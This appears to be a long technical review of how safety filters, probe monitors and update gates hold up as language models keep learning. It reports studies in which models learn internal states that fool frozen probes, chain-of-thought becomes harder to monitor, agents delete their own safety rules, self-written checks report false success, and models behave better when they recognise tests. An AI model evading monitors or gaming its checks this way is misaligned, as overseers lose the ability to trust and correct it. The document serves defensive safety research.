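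These experiments show what happens when someone trains a guard on data unrelated to guarding. Alpaca is a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and it doesn't label requests as harmful or harmless. A developer who updates a guard properly would train it on such labels, as Anthropic did in August, and then check that it still catches harmful content. We can infer little from Hossain and colleagues' results about how much a guard forgets in that case.

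### Adding guards instead of retraining them

A developer can strengthen a filter by keeping it frozen, adding a new one beside it, and blocking anything that either one flags. Everything the old filter blocked stays blocked, because the new filter can only add blocks. A progressive network similarly freezes its old columns and adds new ones, but here there is no need to choose between the filters.

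False alarms add up in the same way. If each guard wrongly blocks 0.05% of queries and the guards rarely block the same ones, 20 guards wrongly block about 1%. Each guard also adds to the running cost. This method can't make a filter more lenient, so it would have suited Anthropic's June update, which added a block, but not its August update, which removed many.

A developer has to change or remove a working guard to correct its old false alarms. A certified region can protect a small classifier head through such changes, but it can't protect a guard that is a language model with billions of weights. The developer therefore has to test each new version of that kind of guard before relying on it.

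## Separately trained monitors

A monitor is a separately trained system that reads a model's reasoning, internal activity or actions and raises an alarm. Unlike a filter that reads only text, it may stop working after an update to the model, because the update can change what the monitor's input means.

Records of actions are the most stable input to a monitor, because a command that deletes a database does the same damage whichever version of the model issued it. Written reasoning is less stable, since an updated model may leave out steps it used to write down. Internal activity has no fixed meaning, because each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, and the meaning of a pattern in those numbers depends on the model's weights.

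The simplest monitor of internal activity is a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's classifier system. It raises an alarm if this score reaches a threshold T:

s(x) = w · h_θ(x) + b

Here h_θ(x) is the model's internal state on prompt x, and w and b are the probe's parameters. A developer can freeze w, b and T, but the score still depends on the model's weights θ, so the share of harmful requests that the probe misses can change with every update.

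### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 5, and three harmful ones score 4, 6 and 7. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 3.5, the probe classifies five of the six prompts correctly. If an update then lowers every score by 4, the order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.89, but the highest score is now 3, so the probe flags nothing. If the update had raised every score by 4 instead, the probe would flag all six.

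Lee and colleagues, who tested whether freezing layers protects refusals, found this pattern in real models. They trained probes at four depths in each of six original models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals, and applied the unchanged probes to the same prompts. Across 72 tests, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 50% to 95% and was 60% or less in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further.

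In another test, which used twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, some probes were right only about 33% of the time, the same score a probe would get by labeling every prompt harmless. These monitors had stopped flagging harmful prompts just when the model had stopped refusing them.

The high AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached about 0.84, although the frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 tests. New probes trained on base models without safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Most of what these probes detect therefore comes from pretraining, which helps explain why they can still detect it after a model loses its refusals.

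### Drift in ordinary updates

Thresholds also fail after updates that nobody intended to be harmful. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on 16 pairs of earlier and later versions of publicly released models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the earlier version and kept it for the later one. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B. In that test, the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest change in any of the 18 tests.

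One update had the opposite effect. When the chat version of Mistral-7B went from v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have noticed neither failure. False alarms would annoy users enough for someone to investigate, but missed violations might go unnoticed for a long time.

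Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model on different kinds of data. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on Alpaca's general instructions. So retraining a model to refuse better may disrupt its monitor more than teaching it something unrelated.

Model updates can also worsen a monitor's ranking of inputs. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two chat models, then fine-tuned the models or quantized them (stored their weights with less precision). The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests after fine-tuning, but in only about 2% after quantization. Across all the updates, it fell by at least that much in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information and 36% for probes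 that detect harmful requests.

The two studies built their probes differently, which may explain why Duan found much larger drops. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each model and averaged its activity over many tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and read only the last token of the prompt. Duan also trained each probe on at most a few hundred examples, while Shire and Kim used 3,200. A well-built probe may keep its ranking through updates that ruin a weaker one. Neither study covers a long series of updates, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps.

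### Repairing a frozen probe

The easiest repair is to move the threshold. The developer stores a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model, and picks the threshold that flags the desired share of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought false alarms back to within a few percent of the target rate in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. That result is almost guaranteed, because the method chooses the threshold to produce that rate, but the repaired probe may catch fewer harmful prompts than before. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, it caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

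Lee and colleagues got a less complete recovery on models that were much more damaged. They trained new probes on the original Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the fine-tuned versions, using prompts that weren't in the probes' training data. Resetting the threshold with 100 harmless prompts raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 60.2% to 71.3%. When they did the same for a model fine-tuned on harmless data, this average fell by 0.5 to 6.3 points, so routine recalibration can make a working probe slightly worse. A repaired probe can detect harmful prompts again, but the model still doesn't refuse them.

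If the ranking has also worsened, the developer can try realignment, which means running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map A that turns the new internal states back into the old ones. The developer then applies the probe to A h_θ(x) instead of h_θ(x). Duan reports that realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Realignment often failed Shire and Kim's stricter test. With one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still too high or too low by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold.

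In Duan's tests, training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts, which a developer who built the first probe should already have.

Recalibrating on live traffic instead of stored prompts can fail if the traffic changes around the same time as the model. Shire and Kim simulated a method that keeps flagging the same share of all requests. When harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% of traffic around the time of the update, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them, because the method corrected for the extra harmful requests as if they were a shift in the scores. Stored prompts avoid this problem as long as they still resemble what users ask.

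### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A probe that detects harmful requests doesn't show what the model will do about them. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for whether a request is harmful and another for what the model will do about it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but after fine-tuning the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

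After fine-tuning, one probe classified requests as harmful or harmless with 98% accuracy for both models. The other, which predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported and agrees with what Lee and colleagues found, but the second half is too strong. The fine-tuned models still refused about three quarters or more of the harmful requests. For the smaller model, always guessing "refuse" would be right about 80% of the time, which leaves a probe little room to do better. AUROC would have been a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Fine-tuning may also have shifted the point at which refusal is determined from the prompt to the written reasoning.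 The training examples contained long written reasoning, and the harmful answers were concentrated in responses that used it. A probe that reads only the prompt would miss a decision made during that reasoning.

The effect was also limited to these two models. It did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in models from the Gemma and Ministral families, or when the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset. Still, a probe for harmful requests is not a reliable way to check whether a constraint has survived an update, because it can score almost perfectly on a model that now complies with twice as many of those requests.

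### A new monitor for each version

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) generates a new monitor for each changed model instead of repairing an old one. The researchers first fine-tuned a chat model on many datasets, one at a time. For each version, they trained a small side network that uses the model's internal states to classify prompts as harmful or not. They then trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to generate the side network for each version.

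To protect a newly fine-tuned model, a developer runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field through it and averages its internal state at each layer. The hypernetwork uses these averages to generate a side network in under a minute. If the side network scores a prompt as harmful, the system refuses it. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

Aliev and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. HyperSafe brought that average below 1% for every version. Accuracy on the models' own tasks fell by less than a point on average, but Llama's fell by about 3.5 points on news classification and on one set of general instructions, probably because the side network refused some harmless prompts.

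A monitor may not have to match the model so closely. Aliev and colleagues generated side networks for four Llama versions, and these worked equally well, without changes, on versions fine-tuned on the same data by a different method. When they left out the field-specific prompts, the harmful rate was still only 0.3%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The variety of the training data mattered more, as the harmful rate rose from 0.05% to 4.88% without any instruction-following datasets.

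The outputs of HyperSafe's side network don't train the model, so in that sense HyperSafe is outside the learning loop. But the hypernetwork calculates the side network's weights from the model's internal activity, so an update to the model changes both the side network and its input. The hypernetwork may not produce a good side network for a version of the model that differs greatly from those it was trained on. All the test versions came from one round of fine-tuning on public datasets, and a model that has learned from its users for months could be very different. The developer can freeze the hypernetwork but has to test each side network it produces.

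### The independence condition

All these repairs assume that the model isn't learning from the monitor. If the monitor's verdicts affect the training signal, the model is in effect trained against the monitor. Suppose a developer adds the monitor's score to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ s(θ)

Training can reduce s either by stopping the forbidden behaviour or by leaving the behaviour in place and changing the internal activity or reasoning that the monitor reads. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two. A monitor is independent of the learner if its verdicts have no effect on the model's updates.

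*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested what happens when a developer deliberately breaks this condition. The researchers took a Llama 3 model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse, and trained each to lower the scores that harmfulness probes gave its answers. When the probes were frozen, the models quickly learned to produce internal states that the probes scored as harmless, but kept giving harmful answers.

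The results were much better when the researchers refitted the probes to the changing model after every training step. Harmful answers fell substantially, while general ability stayed roughly constant. The models rarely refused and often reinterpreted the request instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. The same method made a Qwen3 model more honest under pressure. A new probe trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model.

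This is good evidence against the view that developers should never train on what probes detect. But the probes that worked were neither frozen nor independent, so a low score from them is weak evidence that the model is safe. The researchers had to measure the models' behaviour separately to find out whether they were safe.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar with a fixed internal measure. They penalised any shift along a direction in the model's internal states that separates refusing from complying. Penalising five layers was enough to restore safety in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, penalising seven layers removed the shift in those layers, but it persisted in later ones and the model remained unsafe. Extending the penalty to 14 layers brought harmful answers back to 10.0%.

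A monitor's verdicts can also reach the learner indirectly. Cursor's Composer, for example, learns from users' reactions. If a monitor stopped one of its tasks and the user complained, the complaint could lower the model's reward even though nobody had put the monitor's score into the training data. An agent that keeps notes could also record which of its actions set off the monitor.

A separately trained monitor can still stop working. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models' written reasoning became harder to monitor in two of three training environments even when the reward covered only the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the reasoning harder to monitor in all three.

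### Withholding updates on rejected outputs

One proposal for models that learn during use is to train them only on outputs that the monitor accepts. If the monitor rejects an output, the system discards it and tries again. Because the model is never penalized for being caught, training puts less pressure on it to evade detection. The developer needs enough control over the learning process to delay each update until the monitor has judged the output.

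Training a model only on outputs the monitor accepts compromises the monitor's independence less than using its verdicts as a penalty, but the verdicts still determine what the model learns from. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are acceptable, 8% are violations that the monitor catches, and 2% are violations that it misses. The missed violations make up 2 of every 92 accepted outputs, or 2.2%. A model that learned to imitate the accepted outputs perfectly would commit violations 2.2% of the time instead of 10%. That is a large improvement, but the monitor would miss all the remaining violations, so the developer would see no alarms.

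If the model learns from users' rewards instead, it can drift towards violations the monitor misses, just as it can with a filter. When a missed violation pleases the user more than an ordinary answer would, it gets an above-average reward, so the model will produce more like it.

Threshold drift makes the arrangement less stable. If an update raised the monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 15%, as happened with Mistral, the model would lose 15% of its harmless training data, probably including many legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. If an update halved the share of violations the monitor caught, more violations would enter the next round of training, which would change the monitor's scores again. After each update, the developer would have to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts and test the monitor on known violations.

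A developer can also keep a second monitor and never use its verdicts to decide what the model learns from. In the example where 2.2% of violations were missed, a second monitor that misses different kinds of violations might catch some of those. But it can easily lose its independence. If the developer responds to each of its alarms by adjusting the training until the alarm stops, that process selects for a model that passes the second monitor as well.

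## Checking every update before it is deployed

A developer can let training change the weights freely and still keep a bad update from reaching users by leaving the old version in service until the new one passes a check. This procedure is called an update gate. It doesn't require a safe training method or a frozen component inside the model, but its guarantee depends on how often the check is wrong and how many updates it checks.

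### Propose, check, accept or roll back

Training produces proposed weights θ′ while the current weights θ remain in use. The developer tests θ′, or tries to prove that φ(θ′) ≤ δ, then deploys θ′ if the check succeeds and discards it otherwise. Some systems also try θ′ in real use before the final decision. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot that runs each new control policy for a limited number of trials and keeps the old one as a fallback. The robot adopts the new policy only if that policy also retains the skills that earlier updates added.

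Rolling back an update requires a saved copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared restoring a stored version of an agent with regenerating the steps to undo a change, and only the stored version restored the agent exactly. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of self-improving robots, that even a perfect copy restores only the software. It can't repair a crushed object or take back weapon instructions that a chatbot has already given someone. Updates that could cause serious harm therefore have to be checked before deployment.

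A gate can greatly reduce the number of harmful updates an agent adopts. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested agents that screen cases in a credit pipeline and revise their own instructions. Without a gate, the agents adopted 309 changes that increased their true error. In 49 of 90 runs, they ended up missing more than 10% of the cases they should have flagged. Their false alarms fell, but in many runs only because they had stopped flagging cases. With a gate, they adopted 144 changes, none of them harmful. At 95% confidence, the true rate of harmful changes among those accepted could still be as high as about one in 50.

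### How errors add up

The false acceptance rate is the probability that a gate accepts an update that breaks the constraint. If it is 1%, and the gate judges 100 harmful proposals independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 500 harmful proposals, it is over 99%. To limit the total risk however long the updates continue, the developer has to make the gate stricter over time. One way is to allow a total risk of 5% and spend it in shares that shrink as 1/n²:

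ε_n = 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

Here ε_n is the false acceptance rate allowed for proposal n. The factor 6/π² makes these rates add up to 5% over an unlimited number of proposals. The first proposal gets about 3%, and the hundredth gets about three in a million.

Suppose the constraint is that the model violates a rule on fewer than 0.1% of requests from some population, and the gate accepts an update only if N randomly chosen requests produce no violation. An update with a violation rate of 0.1% or more passes with probability at most 0.999^N. The gate therefore needs

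N ≈ ln(1/ε_n) / 0.001

This comes to about 3,500 tests for the first update, 12,700 for the hundredth and 31,000 for the millionth. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. The first hundred updates need a little over a million tests in total, which is practical if software can judge the answers but not if experts have to read them.

The count n has to include rejected proposals. A developer who trains 20 variants and deploys the one that passes has given the gate 20 chances to make a mistake. The developer also has to draw new test requests each time, or later updates may overfit to the old ones. Luo and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark in which coding agents improved on the evaluations they could query, then lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under hidden disturbances. New requests don't help if they come from the wrong population. *No Free Checker* (2026),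 a survey of methods for checking robots, notes that a failure detector calibrated on familiar tasks can lose its statistical guarantee on unfamiliar ones.

A strict gate also rejects good updates. A model with a true violation rate of 0.02%, a fifth of what the constraint allows, would pass the first gate about half the time and the hundredth only 8% of the time. The developer can accept more of these updates by running a larger test and allowing a few failures.

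### Scrivens's bound

A gate that predicts from the update itself whether it is safe would need less computation than one that runs thousands of tests. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, argues that no such predictive gate can remain both safe and useful indefinitely.

The argument treats the gate as a classifier. It reduces each proposed update to a list of features and accepts the update if the features fall in some region A. Let ε be the share of unsafe updates that fall in A, and u the share of safe ones that do. If the features of safe and unsafe updates overlap, shrinking A to exclude unsafe updates also excludes safe ones. Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, to show that

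u ≤ C ε^b, with b between 0 and 1

where C and b depend on how much the two groups overlap. Suppose the developer makes ε shrink as 1/n^p with p greater than 1, as in the 1/n² budget. Under a mild condition on the overlap, the sum of u over all future steps is then finite, so the expected number of useful updates the gate will ever accept is finite too. Scrivens acknowledges an exception for risk budgets that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

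A second result gives the exact maximum number of safe updates a gate can accept over any fixed number of steps. Suppose a safe update is available at every step, the features of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the false acceptance rates may add up to 1 across all steps. Over 100 steps, the best possible gate can allow a false acceptance rate of 1% at each step, and it accepts 9.2% of safe updates, or about nine in total. Over a million steps, it can allow a rate of only one in a million at each step, and it accepts about 87 safe updates in total.

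### More tests escape the bound

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion depends on the features having fixed, overlapping distributions. A gate that runs more tests over time doesn't satisfy this assumption. Its feature is the number of violations it observes, and the distributions of that number for safe and unsafe updates overlap less as the number of tests grows.

If safe updates never violate the rule and unsafe ones violate it on at least 0.1% of requests, the gate with the 5% budget accepts every safe update, even over a million steps, and its total risk never exceeds 5%. If safe updates violate the rule on up to 0.02% of requests, the gate can use a larger test and allow some failures. Rejecting safe updates and accepting unsafe ones both still become rarer as the tests grow. Only updates with a violation rate close to the limit remain hard to judge.

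Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but the extension still caps how different the safe and unsafe groups can become, and a growing number of tests eventually exceeds any cap. The paper also presents the 87-update ceiling as not depending on fixed distributions, although the formula uses the same curve at every step.

The companion experiments fit this narrower reading. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a 240-weight controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The classifiers judged each update from its weights or from summaries such as their average size. One accepted 42% of safe updates and 37% of unsafe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another rejected every update after step 42. Three other methods had access to full simulations of each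 update, and two of them accepted no unsafe updates. The experiments provide good evidence that a developer can't judge an update from a quick check of its weights, but little evidence about gates that run the updated model.

### The ball verifier

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts any update close enough to weights already known to be safe. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle over a fixed list of journeys. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of movement in the weights. The gate accepts θ if

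‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

where θ₀ is the safe starting point. Inside this ball the path shifts by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on any listed journey. The ball is a round version of the locally invariant domains that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify. In one experiment it accepted all 500 proposed updates, none of them unsafe, and each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation.

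Those 500 acceptances are hard to compare with the classifiers' results. Every accepted update lay inside the ball, which had a radius of 0.0073, so the weights could never move further than that from where they started. Repeatedly accepting the original weights would also produce a high count. The classifiers had judged changes about 30 times larger, and at that size the ball would have accepted fewer than one in a million. When Scrivens steered the updates towards better performance, the controller improved by 2.95% while using 95% of the allowed radius.

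The weights can move further if someone verifies a new centre and draws another ball around it. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. In a typical run, a chain of ten balls let the controller improve by about 10%, but the distance m fell from 0.357 to 0.050, and the last ball's radius was about a seventh of the first's. On a simulated robot arm, the margin grew instead, from 2.88 to 5.61. When Scrivens added obstacles around the arm, one run in five produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. A valid ball can't produce any, so the estimate of L was probably too low.

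Scrivens estimated L in these runs by measuring how sensitive the path was to sample changes in the weights, then adding a safety factor. Provable values of L exist for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but for the largest, the radius of the provable ball is about 770 times smaller than that of the ball based on sampled changes. Chaining also brings back the testing burden, because each new centre needs a full check and each check uses part of the error budget.

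### Balls around language models

*Information-Theoretic Limits* also includes a trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The trial involved training 147,456 additional weights, and a model counted as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. A model could meet this definition by predicting ordinary text well and still answer every harmful request.

The margin in this trial was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so the formula gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector, and all 50 models sampled inside that ball were safe. Of 100 models sampled outside it, eight were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. It seems likely that at least one of those eight was within 97 units of the centre. If so, the formula's full ball contains unsafe models and the estimate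 of L was wrong.

Scrivens then tried chaining on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during 200 steps of fine-tuning. The weights stayed inside the current ball in 158 steps. In the other 42, the model had to pass a new safety test of ten adversarial prompts, which it always did. Passing ten random prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model fails on fewer than about 26% of such prompts. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the finished model still failed one prompt. The ball accepted nearly the same share of steps as before. Scrivens takes this as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety test, but it also means the ball can't make up for a weak test at its centre.

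### Undecidability

Another argument would apply even if the gate could run unlimited tests. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* treats self-modification as an operation that turns one program into the next, and applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether this operation preserves safety. It concludes that no algorithm can always determine whether a general system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. The paper also argues that adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and so just as hard to verify.

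A gate can avoid this problem by rejecting any update it can't verify and leaving the old version running. *Information-Theoretic Limits* defines its verification gates this way. Such a gate is sound, meaning that every update it accepts is safe, but incomplete, because it also rejects some safe updates. The undecidability paper argues only that a verifier can't be infallible, complete and tractable all at once, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that gives up completeness.

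A gate checks each new version after it has been produced, so it also doesn't require a forecast of how the system will change. The paper accepts that someone could in principle verify a single fixed system with finite resources, though the computation might be impractically long. Undecidability therefore limits how much a safely gated system can learn, but it doesn't rule out the gate.

Developers of large language models could deploy almost no updates if each one first had to be proved to satisfy the constraint. They have to rely on tests, and here the paper's warning is more useful. A procedure that examines a limited set of inputs for a limited time can approve every version in a sequence, even if each one violates the constraint in cases the procedure doesn't cover.

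### A verifier that was wrong 91% of the time

The check itself can be faulty, and a system that saves its checks can carry the fault forward. Luo and colleagues report a case from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote and improved control programs for simulated robots. The models' weights stayed fixed, and what they learned went into a library of code and notes. In some runs the agent had no outside judge and had to write its own test of success.

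One agent built a check for whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three the object hadn't moved at all, so the check had no examples of an object that had moved to the wrong place. It later marked 699 attempts as successful, and 91% of those verdicts were wrong. Because the robot stopped when the check reported success, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run succeeded on 4.6% of its final tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without the check.

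The agent would have discovered the error if it had been given independent labels for even a few dozen later attempts, but nothing in the system required it to check a saved lesson again. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that played video games and wrote their own tests. In all 35 combinations of model and game with valid tests, the agents gave themselves a final score of at least 0.70, including some that had failed at the game. Some agents had found a good strategy, then replaced it with a flawed one while rewriting their tests with the same mistakes.

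Luo and colleagues recommend judging each update by evidence the update itself can't change. They cite a robot system whose updater isn't allowed to weaken its own acceptance rule. For a constraint in a chatbot's weights, this means the model must not be able to edit the test requests, the judge that scores its answers, or the threshold for passing.

### Safeguards that a gate can't see

Many published gates check whether an update improves performance. *PACE* (2026) reports that gates which accept any measured gain adopted false improvements 30% to 100% of the time. Its gate collects evidence until it can rule out luck at a chosen confidence level, which removed those errors but also reduced learning. In one test, it kept 78% of a real improvement. *SAGE* (2026) also keeps the current version when the evidence is too weak. These methods reduce mistakes about performance, but they can't detect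 the loss of a safeguard that the performance tests don't measure.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) show how safeguards can be lost even when a gate tests for harm. They gave an agent notes containing login details, some of which belonged to other people. Four written rules told the agent not to use someone else's account, and either of two was enough on its own to stop it. In each round, a gate decided whether to accept the deletion of one rule. Deleting a rule caused almost no visible harm as long as another sufficient rule remained.

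A gate that checked only how many tasks each version solved left the agent unprotected in five of six runs. A stricter gate, which also ran 120 harm tests on each version, never left the agent unprotected, but in five of its six runs the agent ended up one deletion away from losing its protection. A weaker model that relied on different rules misused credentials in 21% of tests when given the surviving instructions.

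Larger tests could make the problem worse. In a second environment, one rule reduced task success by 15 percentage points. The agent kept its protection in all six runs when the gate compared versions on 20 tasks, but lost it in all six when the gate used 40, because the larger test was better at detecting that the agent solved more tasks without the rule. Extra tests help protect a constraint only if they measure whether the agent follows it.

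The researchers also built a gate that checked whether the agent would stay safe if one more safeguard failed. It removed each remaining rule in turn and accepted an update only if the agent stayed safe every time. The weaker model then misused credentials in 4% of tests, compared with 21% after the gate that ran 120 harm tests. The rate was only 0.4% after a gate that required statistically clear gains in task success, because deleting a rule barely affected task success and so rarely passed. In the second environment, where deletions could bring real gains, the agent lost the protection in many runs with that gate. With the gate that removed each rule in turn, the agent kept the protection in every run, but task success fell by 35 percentage points.

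These agents changed written instructions, not weights, but refusals may also have more than one source within a network's weights. If so, an update could damage one source without lowering the refusal rate. A similar test on weights would require finding which parts of the network to switch off, which is much harder than deleting a sentence from the instructions.

### Gates in practice

Philip Thomas and colleagues described Seldonian algorithms in Science in 2019. These learning algorithms include a test that can reject the solution they find. The user defines an undesirable behaviour and the largest acceptable probability of producing it. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate solution and the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the undesirable behaviour. If the limit is too high, it returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee applies to one run, so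 a developer who uses the algorithm for repeated updates still needs an error budget.

The amount of learning lost to a cautious gate varies widely. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated pushing task in which a gate with a very conservative statistical bound accepted no updates. A less conservative gate accepted 31.6% of them when it had 2,000 trials per stage, but the robot learned better when it adopted every update. In another study they cite, accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. Little learning is lost when many proposed updates are bad, because the gate blocks harmful updates as well as useful ones.

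Regulators of medical devices can approve a company's process for checking updates instead of each update. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company might use one to retrain an image classifier for a new type of scanner. *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a method for checking model updates that kept false improvements to at most 1.7% of the updates it accepted. The paper also evaluates the method retrospectively on clinical data. A change control plan is harder to write for a general chatbot, because nobody can list everything it might learn next.

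Developers of chatbots run their own tests before each release, and sometimes reject a major model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Because the older models remained available, rejecting this one delayed the release without interrupting service. One rejection is not enough to show how often the same tests would miss a model with similar faults.

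### Models that update constantly

Checking every update becomes expensive when a model never stops learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of such a model has a half-life, because after enough updates the model is no longer the system that was evaluated. Chan adds in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. With the 5% error budget and the 0.1% limit, one such model would need about 23 million tests on its first day.

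The company can run fewer tests by combining updates. If it collects a day's learning into one proposal, it needs only 3,500 tests on the first day and 12,700 on the hundredth, but its users wait up to a day for each improvement. Cursor makes a similar compromise by updating Composer about every five hours.

A developer could also retest a model only once it has moved a set distance from the last tested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting such limits, called drift bounds. A ball verifier proves that every version within the distance is safe. Without that proof, the developer can only guess what distance should trigger a new test.

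Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which doesn't need an expert to supply the right answer. It checks that a model's behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. A developer could similarly check that rewording a request doesn't change whether a chatbot refuses it. A chatbot that answered every version would also pass, so this check can supplement a test of refusals but can't replace it. Chan also doubts that such methods are sufficient.

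### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that keeps learning could start to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Tests tend to use formal questions and systematic probing, and the model might learn to be more cautious when it encounters them. Chan warns that repeated evaluations could also become part of the training signal, so that a model learns to pass them rather than to be safe.

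A model that recognises tests and behaves better on them would weaken the error budget considerably. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test requests and always behaves well on those. If it violates the rule on 1% of real requests, it does so on only 0.1% of test requests, so a gate meant to certify a limit of 0.1% certifies only 1%. If the model recognises every test, passing gives no information about its ordinary behaviour, however many tests the developer runs.

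Keeping test results out of the training data removes one way for a model to learn to recognise tests, though it may still recognise them from what it learned earlier. Developers can make recognition harder by building tests from real conversations and matching the length, tone and tools of ordinary use. This approach works best for harms common enough to appear in real traffic. Requests for help with a nerve agent are so rare that developers have to write most of the test cases themselves, and a model is most likely to recognise those.

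## Who can remove or rewrite the constraint

Even a perfect update gate fails if someone can deploy new weights without going through it. A filter fails if someone can switch it off, and a monitor fails if someone can raise its threshold. Once a constraint is moved outside the weights, whether it stays fixed therefore depends on who has permission to change it rather than on what the model learns. It is fixed only for those who can't change the filter, the monitor, the gate or the deployment path (the steps by which a new version reaches users), and some AI agents can now change them.

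### A coding agent that replaced its own model

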